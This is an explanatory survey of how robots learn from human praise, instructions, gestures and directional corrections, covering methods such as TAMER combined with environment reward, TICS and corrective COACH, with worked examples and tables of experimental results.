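With a weight β of 1, the totals are 0.7 for left, 0.5 for right and 0.4 for forward, so the robot turns left. The stored action values are still 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4. The model keeps predicting approval after the teacher leaves, so the designer has to decide how long those predictions should count. If β shrinks by 2% after every trip, left stays ahead for 25 trips. By then the robot has tried the left corridor many times, and its own experience can determine which way it turns.

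A model lets praise influence a decision before the robot makes it. Despite the similar names, Najar and Chetouani class action biasing as policy shaping rather than decision biasing, because they reserve "decision biasing" for signals that the robot uses without a model.

A robot can also build a model of instructions and, when the model and its own policy disagree, follow whichever has the higher confidence. Pradyot and colleagues (2012) measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the best and second-best actions. Suppose the instruction model gives left 80% and the other two exits 10% each. Its confidence is 0.7, while the policy's is only about 0.04 (38% against 34%), so the robot turns left. If experience later changes the policy to give right 90% and the other exits 5% each, the policy's confidence is 0.85 and the robot turns right despite the instruction. The robot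 would also ignore good advice if its policy had high confidence in a wrong action.

### Eight ways to add TAMER to environment reward

TAMER agents learned quickly but stopped improving when their teachers stopped giving feedback. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) therefore tested eight ways of using a finished TAMER model to help an agent that learns from environment reward, which they call MDP reward. The agent learned Mountain Car with Sarsa, losing one point per step until the car reached the top of the hill.

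They used the models of two of the 19 teachers in the earlier study, one whose agent had performed near the middle of the group and one whose agent had performed best. They ran each method at least 30 times, with 500 attempts at the hill per run. The table compares each method's total reward over a run with that of Sarsa alone.

| How the agent used the model's prediction | Place | Result |
|---|---|---|
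| 1. Added it to the reward, with a shrinking weight | Reward | Better |
| 2. Gave it to the value function as an extra input | Action values | Consistently worse |
| 3. Used it to set the starting action values | Action values | Not consistently better |
| 4. Added it to the action values wherever the agent used them | Action values | Better |
| 5. Added an extra action, "do what the model prefers" | Set of actions | Better with the best teacher's model, much worse with the typical one |
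| 6. Added it to the action values only when choosing (action biasing) | Choice of action | Best |
| 7. Let the model choose, with a shrinking probability (control sharing) | Choice of action | Second best |
| 8. Rewarded moves to states where the model predicted more approval | Reward | Little effect |

With the typical teacher's model, several methods beat both Sarsa alone and the original TAMER agent, in total reward and in the last 100 attempts. Only methods 6 and 7 collected more total reward than the best teacher's agent. Most of the successful combinations were better after 500 attempts than Sarsa was after 1,000, so their advantage was not just a matter of Sarsa needing more time.

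The starting action values mattered too. Sarsa alone learned best when they started at 0, which is too high in a task where the agent loses a point at every step. The agent finds each action worse than expected and tries another, so it explores widely. Adding a teacher's model interferes with this because the agent tries the recommended actions most, so their values fall first and the untried actions start to look better. Nearly every combination did better when the values started at about −120, roughly the total reward for a reasonably good run. Designers who add a teacher's model to a well-tuned agent may therefore have to retune it.

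Method 8 comes from a well-known way of adding rewards without changing which policy is best. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes this guarantee, which holds if the extra reward has the form γφ(s′) − φ(s), where φ is a fixed score, or potential, for each state. The robot gains reward when it enters a high-scoring state and loses it when it leaves, so the best policy stays the same. Knox and Stone used the model's highest prediction in each state as the potential. This discards the teacher's judgments of individual actions, even though they suggest that human reward mostly carries information about actions. The guarantee also assumes that the potential never changes, but a teacher who is still teaching keeps changing it.

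*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) retested methods 1, 4, 6 and 7 on Mountain Car and on cart pole, in which the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright. It also varied the weight of the human model, because the earlier results used the best of several weights for each method, which a designer would not know in advance.

Action biasing and control sharing were the most effective in both tasks and over a range of weights. Adding the prediction to the action values everywhere was the next most effective. Adding it to the reward helped in Mountain Car but made no significant difference in cart pole, even at its best weight. Knox and Stone conclude that human reward should influence the agent's choices but not the updates to its action values.

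The comparison between action biasing and reward shaping supports this well, since both used a weight that shrank over time. Method 4 kept a constant weight, so its weaker results may come partly from relying on the teacher for too long. Methods 2, 3 and 5 had a different disadvantage, because they altered a value function whose settings the researchers had tuned for Sarsa alone. Both tasks are small simulations, and the model of the teacher came from only two people in one task and from one of the researchers in the other.

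### Letting the teacher step in at any time

In the experiments described so far, the teacher finished before the agent began learning from environment reward. Teachers at home would want to step in whenever the robot does something wrong, so the weight given to the model of their feedback can't just shrink from the first day. In their 2012 study, Knox and Stone made the weight depend on how recently the person had taught the agent in similar situations.

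The program keeps a score between 0 and 1 for each feature of a situation. During teaching, the scores of the active features rise. At all other times, every score decays. The weight in the current situation is

β = c × (e · f) / (the sum of the entries of f)

where e is the list of scores, f gives the strength of each feature in the current situation and c is the largest weight the designer allows. Suppose the junction has a feature of its own and its score rises by 0.2 with every taught step, as in their experiments. After three taught steps there, β is 0.6c at the junction and still 0 in the storeroom. After the teacher leaves, the weight at the junction declines towards 0, and the robot returns to what it has learned from environment reward.

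One of the researchers taught the agents, either from the start or after 20 to 25 attempts alone. Action biasing and control sharing both did better than Sarsa in both tasks. Even the lowest reward on cart pole, from control sharing with late teaching, was almost twice Sarsa's. Teaching from the start gave the highest average reward, but when performance was measured from the start of teaching, agents that had first practiced alone did better in three of four comparisons and equally well in the fourth. With only three runs per condition, the size of these effects is less certain than their direction.

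Control sharing can make it hard for a watching teacher to judge individual actions. The robot switches abruptly between the model's choice and its own, so it may take several good and bad actions in quick succession. Action biasing changes the behaviour more smoothly.

### Mixing the teacher's action with the robot's

An instruction can also steer the current action and train the policy at the same time. Rosenstein and Barto (2002), in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture*, designed a method for actions that are quantities, such as a steering angle or the speed of a joint. A supervisor, which can be a person or a simple control program, proposes an action a_S. The robot's policy, the actor, proposes a_A, and the program adds a small random variation to get a_E. The robot then carries out a weighted mix:

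a = k a_E + (1 − k) a_S

The weight k is the robot's share of control. At 0 the supervisor decides everything, and at 1 the robot acts alone. The same weight divides the learning between two sources of error. In the version from their 2004 paper, *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, the policy's settings w change by

w ← w + α [k δ (a_E − a_A) + (1 − k)(a_S − a_A)] ∇π_A(s)

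Here δ is the critic's error, which is positive if things went better than expected, and ∇π_A(s) measures how the proposed action changes with each setting. The part with δ moves the policy towards variations that worked and away from those that did not. The other part moves it towards the supervisor's action.

Suppose the robot is approaching a bend. Its policy outputs a steering angle of 10° to the left, the random variation changes that to 14°, and the supervisor steers 30°. With k at 0.25, the robot steers 0.25 × 14 + 0.75 × 30 = 26°. If δ is 0.5, trial and error contributes 0.25 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.5 to the correction and the supervisor contributes 0.75 × 20 = 15. If the policy stores one angle for the bend and the learning rate is 0.1, that angle moves from 10° to 10 + 0.1 × 15.5 = 11.55°. The robot therefore keeps some of the instruction after the supervisor leaves, which it would not do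 with decision biasing alone.

In most of their experiments, k started at 0 and rose in each region as the robot visited it, so the robot acted independently in familiar regions and was still supervised elsewhere. The robot could also lower k when it needed help, or a person could lower k if they lost confidence in the robot.

Earlier designs, including Clouse and Utgoff's, passed the supervisor's influence through the critic's error, in effect multiplying a_S − a_A by δ as well. If an inexperienced critic wrongly gives a negative δ, the robot learns to steer away from the supervisor's action, and if δ is close to 0, it learns almost nothing from the supervisor. Rosenstein and Barto's rule avoids both problems, but with it the robot cannot reject bad supervision while k is low.

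They tested the 2004 version on an arm with seven joints that had to reach a target with little effort. The supervisor was a control program that moved every joint straight towards its final position, which works but wastes effort. Over five runs of 120 attempts, learning reduced the effort by about 20%, though the average movement took slightly longer (4.34 seconds instead of 4.16). Performance got worse during the first 10 to 20 attempts because the untrained policy commanded no movement, and mixing this with the supervisor's commands slowed the arm and prolonged the effort of lifting it.

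A mix can also be worse than either proposal when the two disagree strongly. If the supervisor steers left around a pillar and the policy steers right, averaging them may send the robot straight into it. For policies that choose actions at random, Rosenstein and Barto treat k as the probability of using the policy's action, so the robot follows one proposal or the other.

The 2002 paper includes a preliminary test in which a person used a mouse to help a simulated arm put a peg into one of several slots. After five to ten attempts, the arm could propose movements, which the screen showed as short bars. The arm had no information about which slot the person wanted, so the person redirected it with a brief correction and it finished alone. Rosenstein and Barto warn that a supervisor's input can quickly undo what the robot has learned by trial and error. They wanted to weaken that effect on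 learning without weakening the person's control over the robot, but in their rule a single number, k, sets both.

### Learning what the teacher wants

These methods combine a person's signal with a prewritten environment reward. Sometimes no such reward exists, or the teacher wants to use several signals. Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, study robots that must put skills they already know in the right order. They argue that reinforcement learning alone is impractical for many real robot tasks because it requires too much exploration and experience, which is a reason to let a person help in more than one way.

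Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues at Brown University used both praise and instructions to work out the reward itself in *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022). They built on early studies by Chi and Malle, in which most people who trained an agent to behave properly in a medical setting chose to combine the two. In the Brown team's test, an agent had to cross a grid of 50 coloured cells to a goal while staying out of prohibited rooms, a simple stand-in for social norms. The agent learned a reward for each of five colours.

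After every signal, the agent went through the same steps:

1. If the teacher named the action it should have taken, change the colour rewards to make that action more likely in that state.
2. If the teacher gave a score f, change them to make the agent's last action more likely if f is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to f.
3. Work out new action values from the revised rewards.
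4. Turn these into probabilities with the softmax formula and act.

Both signals therefore enter through the policy but end up changing the reward. Suppose the teacher tells the agent to go left at the junction, and the left corridor has a blue floor. The agent may infer that blue floors are rewarding and prefer blue corridors throughout the building. This preference lasts after the teacher leaves and applies in places the teacher never mentioned, but it is a mistake if the colour was a coincidence.

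The teachers were programs that chose at random, at each step, whether to name the best action or score the agent's last one. Agents taught with a mix of the two usually reached the goal and rarely entered prohibited rooms. More instructions tended to reduce violations and more scores tended to help agents reach the goal, though the proportions made only a modest difference. Hsiung and colleagues found that 70% instructions and 30% scores was the best compromise.

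The kind of score mattered more. These mixed teachers scored each action as if the agent would behave perfectly afterwards, with an extra penalty for an immediate violation. Other teachers scored actions by their advantage under the agent's current policy, as convergent COACH assumes people do. With these teachers, agents that gave weight to distant rewards reached the goal but broke many rules, while those that focused on immediate rewards kept the rules but hardly ever reached the goal. Hsiung and colleagues attribute this to the teacher judging long-term consequences while the agent treated each score as a judgment of its last action.

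Their method has no special rule for contradictory signals. If the teacher scores a left turn −2 and then names left as the correct action, the two corrections oppose each other. With equal weight for each signal, the score's correction is twice as large, only because its scale runs from −2 to 2. The experiment didn't test this, since one program supplied both signals from the same knowledge of the task. Hsiung and colleagues suggest that when people disagree, a robot might ask them to resolve it.

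### Comparing how much each signal reveals

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how far different signals narrow down the reward a teacher has in mind. It treats every signal as a choice between possible behaviours. Others, including Metz and colleagues (2025), also combine different signals in a single probabilistic framework.

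The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as distance travelled or contact with a hazard, and the robot has to find the weights w. If the teacher prefers one route to another, and Φ stands for a route's discounted feature totals, then

w · (Φ(preferred) − Φ(other)) ≥ 0

Each such statement rules out some of the possible weights. A comparison of two routes gives one statement. So does a correction, which ranks the improved route above the robot's own, and so does an emergency stop, which ranks stopping above carrying on. A demonstration gives many, because each action in it ranks above all the alternatives in that state. An instruction is like one step of a demonstration, so "left" at the three-way junction gives two statements, that left is at least as good as right and at least as good as forward.

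With five signals of each kind, demonstrations ruled out the most candidate reward functions, followed by comparisons, corrections and emergency stops. With unlimited signals, comparisons ruled out the most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. A demonstration shows only the best behaviour, whereas comparisons can also rank poor routes against even worse ones. So a teacher with little time should show or name the right action, and comparisons become more valuable if there is time for a great many of them.

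This analysis assumes that the teacher never errs, and it doesn't include praise for a single action. If a real teacher says that left is better than right and later says the opposite, an agent that assumes the teacher never errs would conclude that the teacher doesn't care which way it turns, because the only weights that satisfy both statements make the two equally good. The more general version of the approach has a parameter for how reliably the teacher picks the better option, which lets one signal outweigh another, but someone has to estimate it, as with the consistency C in Advise.

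Larian and colleagues prove that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several rewards possible. In a building without stairs, for example, the teacher cannot show whether the robot should avoid them. Their teaching algorithm therefore first picks environments that reveal different things about the reward, then chooses informative signals that take little effort to give within each. With the same feedback budget, the robot lost less reward in new environments than when the teaching was spread evenly.

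## Can praise and blame teach a robot what an instruction means?

Nearly all the methods so far assume that the program already links each instruction, such as "left", to a motor command. Suppose instead that the teacher at the junction raises a fist. The robot's camera detects the gesture and the program classifies it as an instruction, but cannot match it to one of the three exits.

A programmer could enter the meaning of each instruction beforehand. The drawbacks, according to Najar and Chetouani, are that every new task needs someone who can program and every teacher has to use the signals the programmer chose.

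A robot can also learn what an instruction means from praise and blame. If it turns left after seeing the teacher raise a fist and the teacher nods, the fist probably means "left". The nod alone would have taught the robot to turn left at that junction, but knowing what the fist means lets it turn left at the next junction where the teacher raises one, without trying the other exits first.

### How TICS learns a gesture

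In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) built this idea into a program called TICS (Task-Instruction-Contingency-Shaping). Its task model stores how strongly the robot prefers each action in each state. Its instruction model stores the same kind of preferences for each signal, such as the fist. A contingency model records which signals the teacher has given in which states. A shaping component determines whether the robot follows the task model or the instruction model.

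At every step, the program does the following:

1. If the teacher gives a signal, add one to the count for that signal in the current state. The signal with the highest count becomes the state's signal, i.
2. Turn the task model's preferences for the state, and the instruction model's preferences for i, into two sets of probabilities with the softmax formula.
3. Follow the model with the higher confidence (the gap between its two highest probabilities), as in Pradyot and colleagues' method.
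4. After the action a, convert the teacher's verdict into f = +1 or −1 and update the task model: p(s, a) ← p(s, a) + βf
5. Make the same change to the meaning of the signal: p(i, a) ← p(i, a) + βf

The learning rate is β. Because the program stores the signal for each state, the teacher doesn't have to repeat it on later visits, and one misread gesture cannot override several correct ones. If there is also an environment reward, a critic's error changes both sets of preferences in the same way as f does.

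The teacher's praise or blame changes the policy directly, as in Convergent COACH, but the size of the change does not depend on how likely the action already was. Najar and colleagues expect this to make it easier for the teacher to change a settled habit, though they did not compare the two update rules.

### One fist at two junctions

Suppose the correct exit is left at junctions A and B, and the teacher raises a fist at each. All preferences start at 0 and β is 0.5. The table lists the preferences for left, right and forward, in that order, after each visit.

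| Visit | Action and verdict | Junction A | Junction B | Fist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, at A | Right, "wrong" | 0, −0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −0.5, 0 |
| 2, at A | Forward, "wrong" | 0, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 3, at A | Left, "good" | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 4, at B | Left, "good" | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 |

When the robot first reaches B, its task model gives each exit a probability of one third, so the task model's confidence is 0. For the fist, the instruction model now gives left about 58% and the other exits 21% each, a confidence of about 0.36. The robot therefore follows the instruction model and, if it takes the most probable exit, turns left on its first attempt. Praise for that turn raises the instruction model's confidence for the fist to about 0.54. That is higher than the task model's 0.36 at A, so the praise at B also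 makes the robot more certain of what to do at A.

The saving grows with the number of states that share a signal. In a building with 100 three-way junctions, a robot without instructions has to learn 300 preferences. With three gestures, it has to learn nine preferences and remember one gesture per junction, for a total of 109 items. If the teacher invented a new gesture for every junction, the total would be 400, which is more than the robot would have to learn without instructions.

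### What the simulations found

Najar and colleagues tested TICS on two simulated tasks. One was a version of Suay and Chernova's task of sorting plain and patterned objects, with eight actions. The other was a maze with four directions of movement and a goal up to 24 steps away. The simulated teacher preferred one action in each state, used one signal for each action and, by default, judged everything the robot did.

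They ran each test 1,000 times and reported how many steps were enough to learn the task in 99% of the successful runs. This is close to a worst case, so typical runs were faster.

| Fault in the teaching | Sorting, verdicts only | Sorting, with instructions | Maze, verdicts only | Maze, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 503 | 103 | 393 | 39 |
| No instruction in half the states | 503 | 430 | 393 | 113 |
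| 30% of instructions wrong | 503 | 568 | 393 | 253 |
| 50% of instructions wrong | 503 | 1,011 | 393 | 1,756 |
| No verdict for 30% of state-action pairs | No run learned | 160 | About 16,000; 414 runs failed | 55 |
| 30% of verdicts wrong | 4,065 | 643 | 5,681 | 135 |

With a perfect teacher, instructions reduced the number of steps by about 80% in sorting and 90% in the maze. The 39 steps were enough for the robot to learn to read the teacher's four signals, but not to cross the maze alone. It still needs a signal in each square where it hasn't learned the right direction from verdicts.

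The total number of teaching signals is therefore a better measure of the teacher's work. In sorting, the robot needed at most 563 verdicts without instructions, and 106 verdicts plus 53 instructions with them. In the maze, the total fell from 568 to 227, of which 181 were instructions. These savings of 72% and 60% depend on the teacher being able to see which signal the robot has stored for each state and giving another only if that signal is missing or wrong.

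Wrong instructions slowed learning much more than missing ones. With half the instructions missing, the robot still learned faster than it did from praise and blame alone, but with half of them wrong it took at least twice as long. At a 30% error rate, the figure for sorting was slightly worse than without instructions, although TICS was faster in 97% of runs.

Instructions also helped when some verdicts were missing or wrong. A robot that learns only from verdicts can't learn about an action in a state where the teacher never judges it. With TICS, it can learn from a verdict on the same action in another state with the same signal. Pooling verdicts this way probably also explains why TICS did well when some were wrong, since occasional mistakes in different states tend to cancel out. When half the verdicts were wrong, they carried no information, and almost no run succeeded with or without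 instructions.

The robot could also learn what the signals meant from environment reward instead of praise and blame. In the maze, this reduced the number of steps from about 25,000 to 3,011. In sorting, 716 of the 1,000 runs with reward alone never found the shortest sequence of actions, while every run with instructions found it.

But reward alone became unreliable when instructions were rare. With signals in half the states of the maze, the robot needed about 67,000 steps, far more than with no instructions. The maze had several equally short routes, so the robot sometimes learned to go east where the teacher was signalling north, and concluded that the signal meant "east". In a maze with only one shortest route, instructions helped however rare they were. Adding praise and blame also solved the problem, because the teacher could blame the robot for misreading the signal.

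### Teaching Baxter with nods and gestures

Najar and colleagues then taught the sorting task to Baxter, a two-armed research robot. The teacher nodded for "correct", shook his head for "wrong", and gave instructions with nine hand gestures, such as pointing or raising a closed hand. A screen on the robot's head showed the state, the stored gesture, the action and the verdict the robot had detected.

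In the small version of the task, the program recorded only whether an object was plain or patterned, which gave 72 states. In the large version it also recorded colour and size, which gave 864. The table shows averages over four sessions.

| Average per session | Small, verdicts only | Small, with gestures | Large, verdicts only | Large, with gestures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes | 33 | 25 | 67 | 31 |
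| Actions | 235 | 135 | 470 | 166 |
| Verdicts and gestures | 235 | 164 | 466 | 215 |
| Actions the teacher blamed | 135 | 42 | 296 | 33 |

Each session covered a fixed number of objects, whether or not the robot had finished learning. In the small version of the task, the robot learned within 17 minutes with gestures and within 36 minutes without them. In the large version, it learned within 24 minutes with gestures, but without them it had not fully learned the task after an hour.

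The only teacher was Najar, who knew how the program worked, judged every action and used each gesture consistently. The trial also used an older version of TICS, which is based on Q-learning and treats the gestures as a separate set of states. That version matches the newer one when the teacher never omits a signal, but it cannot handle missing signals properly, so the trial shows little about how TICS would work with a teacher who gestures only now and then.

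The trial also lacked a condition in which Baxter knew the gestures from the start. Such a robot could have obeyed every gesture immediately, so the 42 and 33 blamed actions show roughly how many resulted from having to learn what the gestures meant. Both counts are far lower than the 135 and 296 blamed actions in lessons without gestures.

### When "good" is also an unknown word

Baxter had to understand nods and head shakes before it could learn anything else. Grizou, Lopes and Oudeyer (2013) removed that requirement in *Robot Learning Simultaneously a Task and How to Interpret Human Instructions*. Their robot started without knowing what any of the teacher's spoken words meant. The words could be feedback ("good", "bad") or guidance ("go left"), and the robot had to learn their meanings and the task at the same time.

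The robot begins with a list of possible tasks. For each one, it assumes that the teacher has that task in mind and works out what every signal so far should have meant. Similar sounds keep getting the same meaning if the task is right, but usually get different meanings if it is wrong.

*Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the difficulty with a T-shaped corridor whose goal is at the left or right end of the crossbar. Suppose the teacher wants the left end and says "dog" for correct and "cat" for incorrect, an example code from Grizou's *An intriguing AI paradigm*. The robot moves left along the crossbar and hears "dog", then moves right and hears "cat". From this feedback, it can't tell whether the goal is on the left and "dog" means correct, or the goal is on the right and "dog" means incorrect.

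Moving along the crossbar again cannot show the robot where the goal is or what the words mean. But if it goes down into the stem, heading back up takes it towards both possible goals. If it hears "dog" for going up, "dog" must mean "correct" and the goal must be on the left. Moves in the stem alone would teach it the words but not the goal, so it needs to move in both the stem and the crossbar. The program therefore chooses actions partly by how well they distinguish between the remaining combinations of task and meaning.

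Speech and brain signals vary each time, so the program can't rely on exact matches. For each possible task, it leaves out one signal at a time, learns the meanings from the others and checks how well those meanings account for the one left out. Once one task fits clearly better than every other, the program can also assign meanings to the earlier signals, which lets it learn the next task much faster.

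In simulations with recorded words, the 2013 method learned the task and the words together. Adding unknown words improved learning even when the robot already understood some of the others. Grizou and colleagues later had eight people guide a dot across a grid by judging each move in their heads while electrodes recorded their brain activity. In one example, the program identified the first target after 85 moves. Grizou compares this with a typical calibration phase of about 400 moves, during which the user can't control anything.

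The method requires a list of tasks that includes the right one, a list of possible meanings and a teacher who uses signals consistently. In the 2014 study, the task list contained 25 goals, one for each cell of a grid. Listing everything a person might want from a household robot would be much harder. TICS needs no task list, so a teacher can train it on a task nobody foresaw, provided the robot understands the verdicts. Najar and colleagues also point out that the 2013 study reported results with wrong verdicts but not with wrong instructions.

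### Muscle signals as instructions

A person controls a powered artificial arm by tensing muscles, which produces electrical signals with no predefined meaning. In *Simultaneous Control and Human Feedback in the Training of a Robotic Agent*, Mathewson and Pilarski (2016) had a robot learn from reward what such signals meant. They used a Nao robot's arm in place of an artificial limb.

The robot's right elbow bent and straightened in a fixed pattern, and a learning program had to make the left elbow copy it. A man wearing electrodes on his forearm flexed his wrist when the right elbow bent and relaxed it when the elbow straightened. The program received only the left elbow's angle and the muscle signal, so it had to learn which movement each level of muscle activity called for. Its reward came from an automatic comparison of the two elbows, from praise and blame the man gave by pressing keys,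 or from both.

In a typical run with both rewards, the robot learned to copy the movement almost perfectly after about 15,000 steps, or seven and a half minutes. Reward from the man alone gave the worst results. This matters for real artificial limbs because the automatic reward could be calculated only if the correct movement was known in advance, and a wearer's next intended movement isn't. The study had one healthy participant and few trials, so we can't tell from it how well praise from other people would work.

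The program treated the muscle signal as part of the state and had no separate instruction model. This works for a single joint, but a robot that stores each state separately would treat "fist at junction A" and "fist at junction B" as unrelated and have to learn the gesture again at every junction.

Giving instructions and verdicts at the same time is also demanding. In *Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Human Control and Feedback* (Mathewson and Pilarski, 2017), 13 people controlled a simulated Nao robot, judged it, or did both. The robot learned about equally well in all three conditions, helped by an informative automatic reward. People tended to give fewer verdicts when they also controlled the arm, though the difference was not significant. They gave fewer just after the target elbow began to move, when they were concentrating on their own muscles. A robot that relied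 on those verdicts would therefore get the least help just as the instruction changed.

### Private signals in 2026

Large pretrained models have mostly solved this problem for ordinary words. A vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, doesn't need a teacher's praise or blame to learn what "left" or "bowl" means.

Gestures have taken longer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *GIVE* that these models overlook gestures and so misjudge what a person wants when the words are vague. Their method draws the hand's skeleton and a line from the fingertip onto the robot's camera image, and adds a written description of the gesture. *DeicticVLA* (2026) also combines language and pointing in one model. Pointing means much the same thing to most people, so developers can prepare a robot to understand it before the robot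 meets its teacher.

They can't do the same for a fist that means "left" to only one person. The teacher can explain that signal in one sentence to a robot that has a language model, but only if the teacher knows they use it and can describe it. Teachers can't explain unconscious habits this way, or muscle signals, which can also change with the wearer's physical and mental state. A robot still has to learn those from how the person reacts to what it does.

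## How does a robot learn from corrections such as "further left"?

At the junction with three exits, a teacher could name the right exit or rule out a wrong one. A robot driving round a bend has too many options to list, because it can turn its wheels to any angle. If it steers 10° to the left and the teacher says "wrong", it knows to avoid 10° but not whether to steer more or less sharply. To name the best action, the teacher would have to give an exact angle, which is hard to judge by eye. But most people can see that the robot is drifting wide and say "further left".

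The correction "further left" rules out every angle to the right of the current one. Suppose the wheels can turn 30° either way. If the robot always tried the middle of the remaining range, six accurate corrections would narrow 60° to less than 1°. But a single mistaken correction would permanently rule out the correct angle, so practical methods take steps that later corrections can reverse.

### The other method called COACH

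Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar introduced COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans (COACH) in 2015. It differs from convergent COACH, which treats praise and blame as an advantage. The neural-network versions of the two methods are also easy to confuse. Deep COACH, from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, learns from "good" and "bad", while D-COACH, which its developers also call Deep COACH, learns from "more" and "less".

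In corrective COACH, the teacher's signal h has one value for each axis of movement, such as steering or speed. It is +1 for "more", −1 for "less" and 0 for no correction. The signal gives a direction but not a distance, so the designer chooses an assumed error size, e, beforehand. The program also keeps a running prediction, H(s), of the correction the teacher will give in state s. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Control for High-Dimensional State Spaces*, describe the algorithm. For a robot that stores one steering angle per bend, it works like this:

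1. Observe the state and carry out the policy's action.
2. If the teacher sends no correction, change nothing.
3. If the teacher sends one, move the prediction towards it: H(s) ← H(s) + β(h − H(s))
4. Set the step size: α = |H(s)|
5. Change the policy's action for that state by α × h × e.

In the full algorithm, the policy and the prediction are both weighted sums of features of the state, so a correction at one bend also affects similar bends.

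Suppose the learning rate β is 0.5, e is 10° and H(s) starts at 0. The robot steers 10° to the left, but the best angle is about 28°.

| Correction | H(s) afterwards | Change | New angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Further left" | 0.5 | +5° | 15° |
| "Further left" | 0.75 | +7.5° | 22.5° |
| "Further left" | 0.88 | +8.8° | 31.3° |
| "Further right" | −0.06 | −0.6° | 30.6° |
| "Further right" | −0.53 | −5.3° | 25.3° |
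| "Further left" | 0.23 | +2.3° | 27.7° |

Several corrections in the same direction suggest that the angle is far off, so the robot adjusts it in larger steps. When the direction alternates, the teacher is probably fine-tuning, so the robot takes smaller steps. With a fixed step of 10°, the robot would keep switching between 20° and 30° if the correct angle were somewhere between them.

The fourth correction has almost no effect, because the prediction passes close to 0 when the teacher changes direction. The version of the algorithm in *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) adds a small constant to the step size. With a constant of 0.1, the fourth correction would change the angle by 1.6° instead of 0.6°.

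TAMER also predicts the teacher's signals, but it uses its predictions to choose actions. In corrective COACH, the prediction affects only how far the policy moves, and the program never estimates how good an action is.

Celemin's doctoral thesis, *A framework for learning continuous actions from corrective advice* (2018), covers balancing tasks, two-legged football robots and robot arms. Agents advised by non-experts performed better than agents trained with other interactive methods, including ones based on human reward, or with reinforcement learning alone. They also outperformed people who were learning to control the agents remotely. A person can therefore correct a movement without being able to perform it. The tasks all involved continuous movement, so the results don't show that corrections work better than praise and blame when a robot chooses from a short list of actions.

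### Corrections for a neural network

The original COACH needs a designer to choose the features. Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues replaced the weighted sum with a neural network that can learn from camera images in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks* (2018). Their method, D-COACH, turns each correction into a training example by adding the assumed error to the robot's action. If the robot steered at 10° and the assumed error is 5°, "further left" becomes an example with 15° as the correct action. The program therefore treats 15° as the target, though the teacher only said that 10° was too little.

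D-COACH also stores these examples and trains on them repeatedly. In tests with a simulated teacher, agents with this memory learned more from corrections that were wrong 20% of the time than agents without it did from error-free corrections.

But stored corrections go out of date. If later corrections move the angle to 20°, training on the old example moves it back towards 15°. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) explains that D-COACH keeps only a small store of recent feedback for this reason. Batched D-COACH, a 2021 variant by Lopez Bosque, instead learns to predict the correction a person would give to any action in any state, and applies that prediction to the robot's current action, so old feedback stays useful.

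Ten people taught D-COACH to drive a simulated racing car, and it learned much faster than a standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm. An experienced teacher trained another car for about 75 minutes. It averaged 903 points, just above the 900 that counts as solving the task, over 20 evaluations of 100 random tracks each. Scores in those evaluations ranged from 895 to 909.

Some of the knowledge in these lessons came from the designers. When a person pressed "left", the program also reduced the acceleration, since a driver normally slows down for a bend. With human teachers, this worked better than correcting each axis separately.

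Before teaching began, the first version also needed a recorded session in which the network learned to compress images. In the 2019 version, the network learns this during the lesson. Ten people taught both versions two driving tasks, and the 2019 version cut their time by about 45% in one task and more than 80% in the other. Most of the saving came from skipping the recorded session, because the two versions learned at similar speeds once the corrections began. An experienced teacher also trained a real Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, to drive well in six minutes.

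### Leaving the fine tuning to a reward

Corrections become harder to give as the robot improves, because small errors are difficult to see. A reward function can measure these small errors. In policy search, a type of reinforcement learning, a robot tries several slightly different versions of a movement, scores each one and shifts its settings towards the versions that scored well. Celemin, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement learning of motor skills using Policy Search and human corrective advice*, let a person correct the movement during these attempts. The corrections guide which versions the robot tries, and the scores limit the damage from bad advice.

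One test was ball-in-a-cup, a game in which the player swings a ball on a string and catches it in a cup. A person may be unable to demonstrate the movement because they don't know how many swings a robot with limited acceleration needs. They also can't stop the arm to reposition it without ruining the swing. But they can tell the robot to change part of the movement and watch what happens, which teaches them about the task too. The robot learned about four times faster with this advice than with policy search alone. In simulated reaching tasks, an arm with 50 joints learned tens of times faster.

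The thesis compared two ways of combining a teacher's corrections with policy search. In one, the teacher corrects the robot until they can't improve it further, then policy search takes over. In the other, the corrections and policy search happen at the same time. With both methods, the robot improved quickly at first because of the corrections, and the final result was less sensitive to the teacher's mistakes.

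Nobody could correct 50 joints separately, so the teacher corrected the position of the end of the arm, and the program translated that into joint movements. This translation is harder for robot hands, because the fingers have to move together and the right combination of movements depends on the object. Detailed models of the human hand have 20 to 25 independent movements.

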